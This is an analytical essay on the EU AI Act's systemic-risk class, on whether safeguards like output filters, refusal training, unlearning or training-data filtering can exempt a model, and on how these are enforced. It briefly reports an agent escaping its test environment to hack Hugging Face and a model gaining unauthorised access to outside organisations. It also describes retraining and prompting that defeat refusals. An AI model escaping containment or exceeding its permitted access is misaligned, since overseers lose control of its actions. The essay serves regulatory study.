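A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. In a reassessment, the Commission considers whether the model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII". A large fall in the number of users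 would be relevant, and evidence that the model had dropped well behind the leading models might be too. A new output filter would be a new reason, but it would be hard to connect to any of the criteria.

Only providers of models that the Commission designated in this way have this right. Article 52 gives no matching right to providers whose models entered the class automatically because of their capabilities, which is awkward when a model has simply aged. These providers must rely on the Commission's willingness to consider later evidence, or on any conditions for reassessment in its decision.

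### Whether the Act supports the Commission's reading

The case for paragraph 40 begins with the definition of systemic risk. If the risk is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and safeguards leave those capabilities in place, the source of the risk remains. The legislators came close to making this point in recital 111. They reasoned that because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities".

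The duties on providers support the same conclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces the legislators' explanation that providers of models presenting systemic risks should have duties aimed at identifying and mitigating those risks. A duty to mitigate a risk presupposes that the risk exists. If successful mitigation meant that the model had never presented the risk, the duty would apply only to providers who were failing at it. The European Commission considers a model with good mitigations to still present systemic risk, though the risk may be acceptable.

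The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) also supports the Commission's position. Leading developers routinely use refusal training and output filters. If these safeguards were grounds for a rebuttal, developers could ask to remove from the class most of the models it is meant to cover, and rebuttals would not be limited to exceptional cases.

The provider's best reply relies on the same sentence of Article 52(2), which allows a rebuttal for a model that does not present systemic risks "although it meets that requirement". The requirement is to have high-impact capabilities. Taken literally, then, a model can have those capabilities and still not present systemic risks, so capability alone cannot settle the matter, whatever recital 111 suggests. The European Commission accepts this in an FAQ, which allows a provider to argue that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities or that it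 does not present systemic risks "for other reasons". Paragraph 40 excludes mitigations from those other reasons, although Article 52(2) contains no such exclusion.

Whether a safeguard is one of a model's "specific characteristics" depends partly on the safeguard. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so a lawyer could plausibly call the resulting behaviour a characteristic of the model. The screening program is a separate piece of software. Server security is a characteristic of the provider, and the weights would be just as dangerous if stolen. On this argument, refusal training is the only one of the three safeguards in the opening case that could qualify, and Anthropic and others have found that people can get around it with prompts.

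A second argument for the provider starts from the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the influences on systemic risk. If the risk depends on how a company releases its model and how easily others can remove its protections, then a model on a secure server with durable protections presents less risk. That is true, but a factor that affects the size of a risk need not decide whether a model belongs in the class. Recital 111, which deals with classification directly, allows thresholds to take account of how a provider will place its model on the market but does not mention guardrails. The wording of recital 110 also implies that people can remove guardrails, which is a reason not to let a model's legal status depend on them.

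In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue from the Act's purpose and structure that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. They give the example of a model with near-perfect guardrails, which might have the capabilities without the risk.

One can accept their general point without accepting the example. The definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm and risks that "can be propagated", so it includes possible harm as well as present harm. Safeguards do fail, and a provider can change them. If a model can break into servers, harm after its filter fails is foreseeable even if the filter has worked so far. The model would escape the definition only if its safeguards were so reliable that their failure was unforeseeable. Nobody has shown how to build such safeguards for a leading model,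 and the Fable 5 episode gives little reason to expect them soon.

This argument changes what a provider may try to demonstrate, but it affects the burden of proof less than it might seem to. Even if systemic risk is a separate element, Article 52(3) requires the provider to demonstrate its absence.

If mitigations don't count, it is unclear which models the wording of Article 52(2) could still cover. The Commission's FAQ describes a model that presents no systemic risks "even without implemented safety and security measures", but gives no example. One candidate is a model with high-impact capabilities that matches the leading models in mathematics and translation but never learned anything useful about weapons or hacking. On this reading, a model's "specific characteristics" would not depend on its provider's continuing good conduct, but applying the provision would require a way to tell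 a missing capability from a hidden one.

On balance, the Commission's reading is better. The rest of the Act makes little sense if the legislators wanted providers to leave the systemic-risk class by adopting the safeguards it requires, and the literal reading of Article 52(2) shows only that capability is not the sole consideration. The question is still open, because the Commission's FAQ answer about safety measures is "Generally, no", which leaves room for an unusual case. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could ask the EU courts to annul a rejection, and the judges would not have to follow paragraph 40.

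Hacker and his co-authors propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the test for which models the duties cover, which would avoid the argument. Legislators could then admit that they had chosen the covered models by practical criteria, such as computation, benchmark scores or the size of the company. Even if a provider's safeguards had made the risk small, that would not affect whether the duties applied.

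### What the Commission has done so far

It is not publicly clear whether the Commission has decided any rebuttal. Its guidelines could not have described a case because they date from before the duties applied, and its FAQs contain only general explanations. Paragraph 40 therefore states how the Commission intends to apply the law, but no published decision shows how it handles a well-argued case.

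It is similarly hard for outsiders to tell which models are in the regulated class. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's page for Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and it is unclear whether one exists. Without a list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has left the class, or why. A public record would be an easy check on any exemption for safeguards, because researchers could see which models were no longer subject to the duties and watch for changes.

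The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, must have some working list of its own. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), by a lawyer who represents providers, describes the formal requests that the office sent on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The office sent additional questions about Article 55 duties to providers of models with systemic risk, which required a view on who those providers were.

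The computation threshold is under discussion but had not changed by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission said in an earlier Q&A that it could adjust the figure or introduce additional thresholds. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside for now. It was uncertain whether the items set aside could still go ahead that year.

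By April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to set one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Many of them will not be among the most advanced, so their providers will have legitimate grounds for a rebuttal based on capability. Each rebuttal takes time to prepare and assess, and the duties apply in the meantime. A higher threshold would release these providers from the duties without individual rebuttals, because their models are less capable and regardless of what safeguards they have.

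## Where safeguards count under the EU AI Act

Safeguards can help a provider comply with the Act even if they cannot remove it from the systemic-risk class. Article 55 gives providers in that class four duties, one of which is to mitigate the risks from their models. A good output filter helps a provider do this and may be the reason it can release the model at all, but the duty applies however good the filter is.

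### What the four duties do

Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Only some of these duties reduce risk directly. The provider and the regulator use the rest to learn how large the risk is. An exemption for well-protected models would end all of these duties.

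| Duty in Article 55(1) | Safeguard or source of information? | What an exemption would end |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model | Information | Tests of what the model can do and whether people can get past its safeguards |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Both | The obligation to keep refusal training and filters working, and to reassess the risk |
| (c) Track and report serious incidents | Mainly information | Reports to the regulator that a safeguard has failed |
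| (d) Protect the model and its infrastructure | Safeguard | The obligation to keep thieves away from the weights |

Evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. According to recital 114, which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act Service Desk website, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first goes on the market, using internal or independent outside testers as appropriate. A test provides evidence, but it doesn't make a model safer until someone acts on the result. The provider in the opening case relied on this kind of evidence when it asked to leave the class.

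Refusal training and output filters count towards the duty to assess and mitigate risks. The duty covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use, so a provider cannot meet it only by filtering what the public sees. Under Recital 114, providers should also assess and mitigate risks continuously, so one good test result is not enough.

Incident reports matter most when a safeguard fails. The Act requires them "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets deadlines in its safety and security chapter. A provider has two days to send a first report after learning that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The provider must later analyse the cause, including any way people got around its safeguards.

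Cybersecurity is itself a safeguard, and the other safeguards depend on it, because a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Samwald and colleagues cite recital 115 of the Act as part of the legal basis for both security and incident reporting. Under their chapter, a provider must protect a model's weights until it securely deletes or publishes them.

### From a biological risk to a decision on release

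Suppose the provider in the opening case signs the Code and has to decide whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues describes a full assessment in four steps. The provider identifies the risk, analyses it and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and starts again.

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider that is certain its filter blocks every dangerous question about pathogens must still list biological weapons as a risk. It then writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, such as a person with some laboratory training using the model in place of an expert adviser.

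To analyse the risk, the provider reviews outside research, tests the model, works out how its use could lead to harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Testers have to get at least as much out of the model as the people in the risk scenario could. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. They also need enough engineering support to notice when refusals make the model look less capable than it is. The Code is clearer about testing without safeguards than Annex XIII, whose criteria for designating models leave the point open.

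Suppose the helpful-only version gives real help to volunteers with little training. The provider then tests how well its refusals and filter hold up against attacks, including prompts designed to get around them and retraining that removes the refusals. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. The provider must also report to the AI Office how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the model at full performance. In the earlier numerical example, it would report both the inherent risk of 100 and the residual risk of 4.

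Next, the provider compares its findings with risk tiers it has defined. For biological weapons, the tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. One tier might be for models that are no more helpful than a textbook, another for models that give a novice real help, and a higher one for models that help an expert make something new. The provider's safety framework, which the AI Office can read in full, describes the safeguards each tier needs.

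If the tiers depend on capability alone, a better filter does not move the model to a lower tier, so the provider can't use the filter to argue that the model doesn't need one. Providers may add risk estimates to a tier's definition, which could allow some of that reasoning, but the definition must still include capability.

The decision also needs a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability, and safeguards that attackers get around or switch off. Suppose the provider will accept at most 10 units of harm a year and estimates 8, but the true figure could be twice that, or 16. It should not release the model yet. It adds a second filter, limits some biology functions to vetted users, and repeats the assessment, which gives an estimate of 4. Even if the true figure is twice that, it is below 10, so the provider can release the model.

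The provider can release the model without the AI Office's approval, but it normally has to supply a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must give the provider's reasons for finding the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, such as failure of the filter. If the provider later plans a change to the model that would materially undermine those reasons, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before making the change available.

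Keeping the model in the class means that the provider would have to show that the risk was acceptable without its screening program before switching the program off. The provider's own tests suggest that the risk would not be acceptable.

The weakest part of this process is that the provider sets the tiers, the limit and the margin itself. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power, and that nobody compels providers to disclose how they define "safe" or decide when to stop testing. The claim about disclosure is too strong for signatories, who must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and describe how they decided to proceed. But a provider can write a long justification for a lenient limit, and two providers with equally dangerous models may reach different decisions. Martino Lena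 proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them, which would at least let outsiders compare providers.

### Lighter treatment and the risk of circularity

The Code lets providers do less in some circumstances. The original problem could return on a smaller scale if having safeguards excused a provider from keeping them effective or from showing that they work.

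The broadest relief comes from a recital to the Code, in which Samwald and colleagues write that the degree of scrutiny, and especially the detail in documentation and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Providers also do not have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. If "risk" here meant residual risk, a provider with a strong filter could write less about it, and the AI Office would have less evidence that the filter was strong.

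The Code's glossary mostly rules out exempting a model because it has safeguards. When providers assess risk, the word "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with "limited or no" safeguards. How much work a provider must do therefore depends largely on what the model could do without safeguards. Safeguards still have some influence, because the Code's list of risk sources includes how easily attackers can remove guardrails. But the more a provider relies on its safeguards, the more testing they need, so a provider that uses a filter to justify release can't test that filter lightly.

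The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. Under another recital, signatories will often have to adopt at least this standard "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with something less advanced. For example, a model that does no better than chance on a simple biology test, even after testers have tried hard to improve its score, might not need an expensive study with volunteers.

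The exception suits a model that lacks a capability much better than one with a filter. A provider could argue that a basic filter rules out the risk, since the recital mentions less advanced "measures" as well as methods. But it would struggle to show this conclusively, because Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks probably impossible. The exception also concerns how advanced a measure must be, so it doesn't permit a provider that relies on a basic filter to remove it.

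The most detailed relief is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, and three conditions apply:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
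- The provider knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier.

The reference model has usually completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. A model that hasn't can still serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, dates the final version to 10 July 2025. The provider must also know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This exception should matter less over time, because it covers a new model only if that model is barely more capable than one from mid-2025.

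If a model qualifies for a particular risk, its provider does not need to have independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk, or give them free access to do so after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models, and may also be able to avoid publishing a summary of its Model Report. The provider still has to run its own evaluations, keep adequate safeguards, report incidents and explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

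These conditions prevent a provider from using stronger safeguards to offset higher capability. Suppose a new model scores much higher on biology than its predecessor but has a filter that more than offsets the added risk. The model doesn't qualify because its scores are too high, even though its residual risk is lower. Refusals should not artificially lower the scores either, since the Code's rules on drawing out a model's full performance apply to these benchmarks.

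Problems arise when two models are equally capable but their safeguards differ in ways that nobody has noticed. Suppose a reference model has a residual risk of 4, and its successor gets the same benchmark scores. The provider has repeated the refusal training for the new model, but the result is easier to get around, and the true residual risk is 12. The benchmarks measure capability, so they do not reveal this. The provider must still run its own tests of the safeguards, which might reveal it. If those tests miss the difference, the provider can truthfully report that it knows of no relevant difference and go without the outside evaluators who might have found it.

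This is a small version of the circularity, because a claim of safety removes part of the evidence for that claim. It is much less serious than exempting the model from the class, since the provider must still keep its safeguards and the model does not alternate between being regulated and unregulated. A short outside test of the new model's safeguards would supply most of the missing evidence, and the provider could still skip the rest of the outside evaluation.

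If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because attackers have found a way past its safeguards, the provider has six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements for the newer model. During that time, the same attack may well work on both models. The provider must still update its Model Report within a reasonable time if the attack undermines its reasons for finding the newer model acceptable, but it could delay outside evaluation.

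It is also unclear whether providers can chain these comparisons, using each new model as the reference for the next. The Code requires most reference models to have completed the full assessment, which arguably excludes a model that skipped part of it. If chains were allowed, five successive gains of 3%, each small enough to disregard, would compound to about 16%.

Providers can also skip the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. This exemption depends on what others have published, not on the provider's own security, so it isn't circular. But the wording is unclear about whether the model must be inferior in every respect. A model that is weaker overall but better at biology could still be worth stealing.

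### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is a recognised way for a provider to show that it complies with Article 55. A provider that does not sign has the same duties, and until a European harmonised standard is available, it must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this also applies to open-source developers whose models present systemic risk.

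Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its duties, and the Commission can still find a signatory's safeguards inadequate. A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight, because a provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers.

Signing also leaves the model's designation in place. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so its commitments would no longer cover a model that the Commission removed from that class. A provider's signature therefore cannot guarantee that the provider would keep its safeguards after the model's removal.

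### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check a provider's account of its safeguards. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. Stan reports that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, request any level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the weights. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of what the evaluators do. Evaluators can therefore compare a model with and without its filter, and the provider cannot watch the tests and fix only the weaknesses the evaluators find. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

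In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It can also make a provider's commitments binding, and it can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them or the systemic risks from the model change significantly. Better safeguards may help a provider end an investigation, but its model stays in the class.

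The AI Office has begun to use these powers, and its requests closely match the duties in Article 55. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying in October that the office had requested information on security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. An exemption would leave the regulator without evidence in these areas. The office does have some other sources. Mätzler notes that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models.

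Two incidents from the summer have become the first test of enforcement. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

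Incident reporting already has gaps. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A regulator that depended on such reports to monitor models outside the class would have even less information.

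There is also a dispute over whether the duties cover the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the rules may therefore not cover the model OpenAI blames. Yet Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks from "the development" of models with systemic risk, and providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission has a reasonable case that the duties start before release. If that argument fails, the duties may not apply during internal testing, when developers have good reason to run a model with few of its safeguards.

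## Telling a missing capability from a safeguard

A rule that takes account of a model's capabilities but ignores its safeguards has to distinguish a missing capability from a safeguard, and users can't do this from the model's replies. Suppose two models both fail to explain how a virus could be made to spread more easily. One provider trained its model to refuse such questions, while the other kept virology out of the training data. Only the second model lacks the capability, so only its provider has a good reason to have its model removed from a class that the law defines by capability.

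It helps to ask who could undo each measure, what they would need to do it, and what testers would find if they set aside the model's safeguards. The table gives the answers for five measures, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Measure | Who can undo it, and at what cost | What testers find with safeguards set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The provider can switch it off, and a thief can run the weights without it. Almost free | The full capability |
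| Refusal training | The provider can return to an earlier copy of the model, and anyone with the weights can retrain it a little. Cheap | The full capability, once they get past the refusals |
| Removal of knowledge after training | Anyone with the weights can retrain the model. Cheap | Little at first, but much more if they retrain the model |
| Filtering of training data | Anyone with the weights and good data on the missing subject. Easy for the provider, harder for others | Little, unless they supply the missing information or retrain the model at length |
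| Training a narrow model | Anyone willing to pay for what is close to a new model | The full capability within the narrow field and little outside it |

### Measures that leave the knowledge in place

Output filters are the clearest case of a safeguard, and testers already know how to disable them. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the public versions of those models run with the safeguards on. Refusals are harder to disable because they are in the weights and remain when a tester switches off everything around the model.

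*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small update to the model's weights.

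Removing knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, is harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing. The treated models appeared to lack the dangerous knowledge under ordinary questioning. But the protection soon stopped working when the team retrained them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. A company that retrained such a model on its own documents might accidentally undo the protection.

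A tester who only asked the model questions would therefore record a capability as missing, even though retraining would show that the model still had it. The law should treat this kind of unlearning as a safeguard. A provider that wants it treated as a missing capability should have to show that the knowledge does not return when testers try to recover it.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data is more likely to remove a capability, and O'Brien and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether it does. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model used all the data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training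 data. In the last stage of training, a less strict version passed the flagged documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The team measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder format, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not decline overall.

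The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose only protections were added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either.

This is strong evidence that filtering works differently from refusal training, but the attack was small. It used about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and each attempt took around 17 hours on two advanced chips, which might cost $100 to rent for that long. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run such an attack could easily run a longer one. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data, since other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the documents and questions they used. Truly dangerous material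 would probably be harder to collect.

A provider doesn't face that obstacle, because it ran the filter and can keep whatever the filter removed. In this experiment, the filter removed roughly 40 billion tokens, assuming the removed documents were of average length, which is more than a hundred times what the attack used. A provider whose model left the regulated class because of a data filter could train the model on the removed documents the following month. Filtering therefore protects much better against a thief than against a provider that changes its mind, and an exemption has to guard against both. The provider would at least have to train the model on those documents deliberately, whereas an output filter can weaken through neglect.

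A filtered model can also use information it never learned if someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The extra danger may be modest, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But it matters whether testers give a model a search tool, because a capability that may look absent without one may partly return when the model can search.

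These were small models, and the team stopped training them before they could compete with others of their size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 7 billion parameters. It warns that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only their models' factual knowledge, which is just one of the things an attacker would need. They did not test whether anyone could use the models to do harm.

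### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, so the company could not rely on an output filter. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during development, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for the middle stage of training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. The company removed both before releasing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

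To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without removing the security data. Both were given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. An attempt succeeded if the model made the target run code the model had chosen. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%.

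The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so the model still succeeds 81% of the time. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 percentage points over K3, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Moonshot had made its model less capable of hacking than it might have been, but not that the capability was missing.

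Several things may explain why filtering did so much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from the same base as K3 and removed the data only from later training, so the model kept whatever the base had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on skills that a model needs for ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that a model can learn only from a small part of its data, and the ability to understand a large program is not that kind of knowledge. The tests also differed, since *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions and the test here required a working attack.

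Maier points out that outsiders cannot check Moonshot's comparison with closed models because the test is internal. But the comparison of versions with and without the data is unusually informative, and he suggests that other developers could be asked for the same. A regulator would learn much more from such a comparison than from a provider's assurance that it had filtered its data.

Kimi K3 also shows how a provider can bring a capability back without trying to. The model did well on general benchmarks but was weak at hacking. In CAISI's joint tests with the UK institute, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code, while the strongest models succeeded on an average of 20.

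The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, K3 lacked the capability because of Anthropic's safeguard. The explanation is unproven, but the weakness did not last. More reinforcement learning raised the score on Moonshot's test from 33% to 81%, even with the security data removed. Because K3.1 Pro is built on the same base, the European Commission would probably treat it and K3 as a single model. An exemption based on K3's weakness at hacking would have needed review by the next release.

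### The opening in the EU guidelines

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider could describe the filtering of its training data as a mitigation, which would not help its rebuttal, or as a fact about the model's data, which might. Paragraph 40 prevents providers from relying on "mitigations" in a rebuttal, and the Code of Practice gives the filtering of training data as an example of a safety mitigation. But under paragraph 35, providers are invited to give information about "data curation and processing techniques" to show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities.

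The two paragraphs are compatible if the Commission considers only what the model can do. A model without knowledge of virology has the same gap whether its provider filtered the subject out for safety, to save money or by mistake. The Commission can then use the filter as evidence to help explain a test result, but it gives the provider no credit for good intentions.

This works less well before training, when a data filter is only a plan that the provider can abandon as easily as a planned output filter. It would be safer to give planned filtering little weight until tests of the finished model confirm that it worked.

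In most cases the argument would fail anyway, because the Commission assesses whether a model's general capabilities are among the most advanced, and a model can meet that test without being good at everything. Suppose the Commission averaged scores from 20 subject tests, and the leading models scored 80 on each. If a provider removed virology from its model's training data, and the model's virology score fell from 80 to 25, no better than guessing, its average would fall only to 77.25. The model would still be close to the leaders.

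A more precise filter weakens the argument further. O'Brien and colleagues regarded it as a success that their filter left general ability intact, but a leading model that kept its general ability would also stay in the EU's class. For example, Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks. That is above the 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just below the 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Losing 9.5 points on a hacking test would not move such a model out of the leading group.

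A provider could concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risks. It would then have to address every systemic risk, and removing knowledge of virology does nothing to prevent large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control or harmful manipulation, all of which the Code requires signatories to consider. Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking ability is hard to remove from a model that programs well. The ability to manipulate people may be harder to remove, because it depends on general skill with language, and O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering does little to suppress general tendencies in behaviour. If a provider removed enough to eliminate all of these risks, its model would probably no longer match the most advanced ones, and the provider could use the simpler argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

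### ESM3 and the limits of narrowness

Training a narrow model from the start can keep it out of the EU's systemic-risk class, which includes only general-purpose models, but narrow models are not necessarily safe. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even above that threshold, such as a model that only transcribes speech or one that only models weather or other physical systems.

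ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, appears to fall outside the rules for this reason. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest, which is useful for designing vaccines and medicines. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 could also help someone make a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that the model could make four of them easier. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The developer offers the two larger versions only through its own service, which filters for safety.

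The danger is uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on documentation and their own judgement, not experiments, and they cite other researchers who think that today's biological models are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. But their legal point holds even if the risk is small, because risk plays no part in how these models are classified. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the input and output types the Commission should consider when designating a model, but that list applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, and the guidelines tie generality largely to human language.

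They overstate the computation used to train the smallest version. Their figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for the smallest version's 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. The smallest version, which anyone can download, would then be below even the 10^23 threshold. This strengthens their complaint that the rules miss such models, but it weakens their suggestion that a broader reading of "language" would be enough to include them.

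A leading language model with no knowledge of biology currently stays in the class, even though a model limited to biology is excluded. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret generality more broadly, or that legislators let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it isn't general-purpose. The second change would be slower but more reliable.

### How American drafters drew the line

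American drafters have more often written tests around particular dangers, so the difference between a safeguard and a missing capability matters more. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined "dual-use foundation models" as large, broadly applicable models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer provided it to users with technical safeguards against such uses.

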